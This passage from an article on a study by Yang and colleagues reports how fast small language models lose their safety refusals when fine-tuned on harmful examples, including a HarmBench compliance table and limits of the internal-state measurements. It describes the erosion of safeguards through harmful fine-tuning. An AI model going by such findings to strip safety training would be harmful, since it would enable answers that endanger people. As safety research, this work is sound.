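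Yang and colleagues then trained both models in each pair on harmful examples again. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests the models answered.

| Model | Safety training only, after 200 harmful examples | Earlier harmful training, after 200 | Safety training only, after 1,000 | Earlier harmful training, after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 18.5% | 25.4% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 4B | 32.9% | 44.8% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
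| 7B | 43.3% | 47.3% | 45.8% | 51.5% |

The models previously trained on harmful examples lost their safety faster at first, although for the 7B models, the gap after 200 examples was smaller than the variation between training runs. They may have been relearning answers, because the new harmful examples came from the set they had already seen. They had also trained on 1,000 more examples overall, and the study has no pair in which those extra examples were harmless.

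The internal measurement has limits too. Each model was reading its own answer, so differences in how the refusals were worded could affect the later word lists. The result also depends on the lens, since with the simpler logit lens the difference disappeared in the 0.5B model and shrank in the other two. Finally, counting dangerous words does not measure how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so Yang and colleagues cannot say whether d′ differed.

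Even so, the experiment shows why equal refusal rates are poor evidence that two models have the same internal states. It also makes differences in internal states harder to explain. If GPT-OSS-20B and an R1-distilled model represent harm differently, any part of their separate histories could be the cause.
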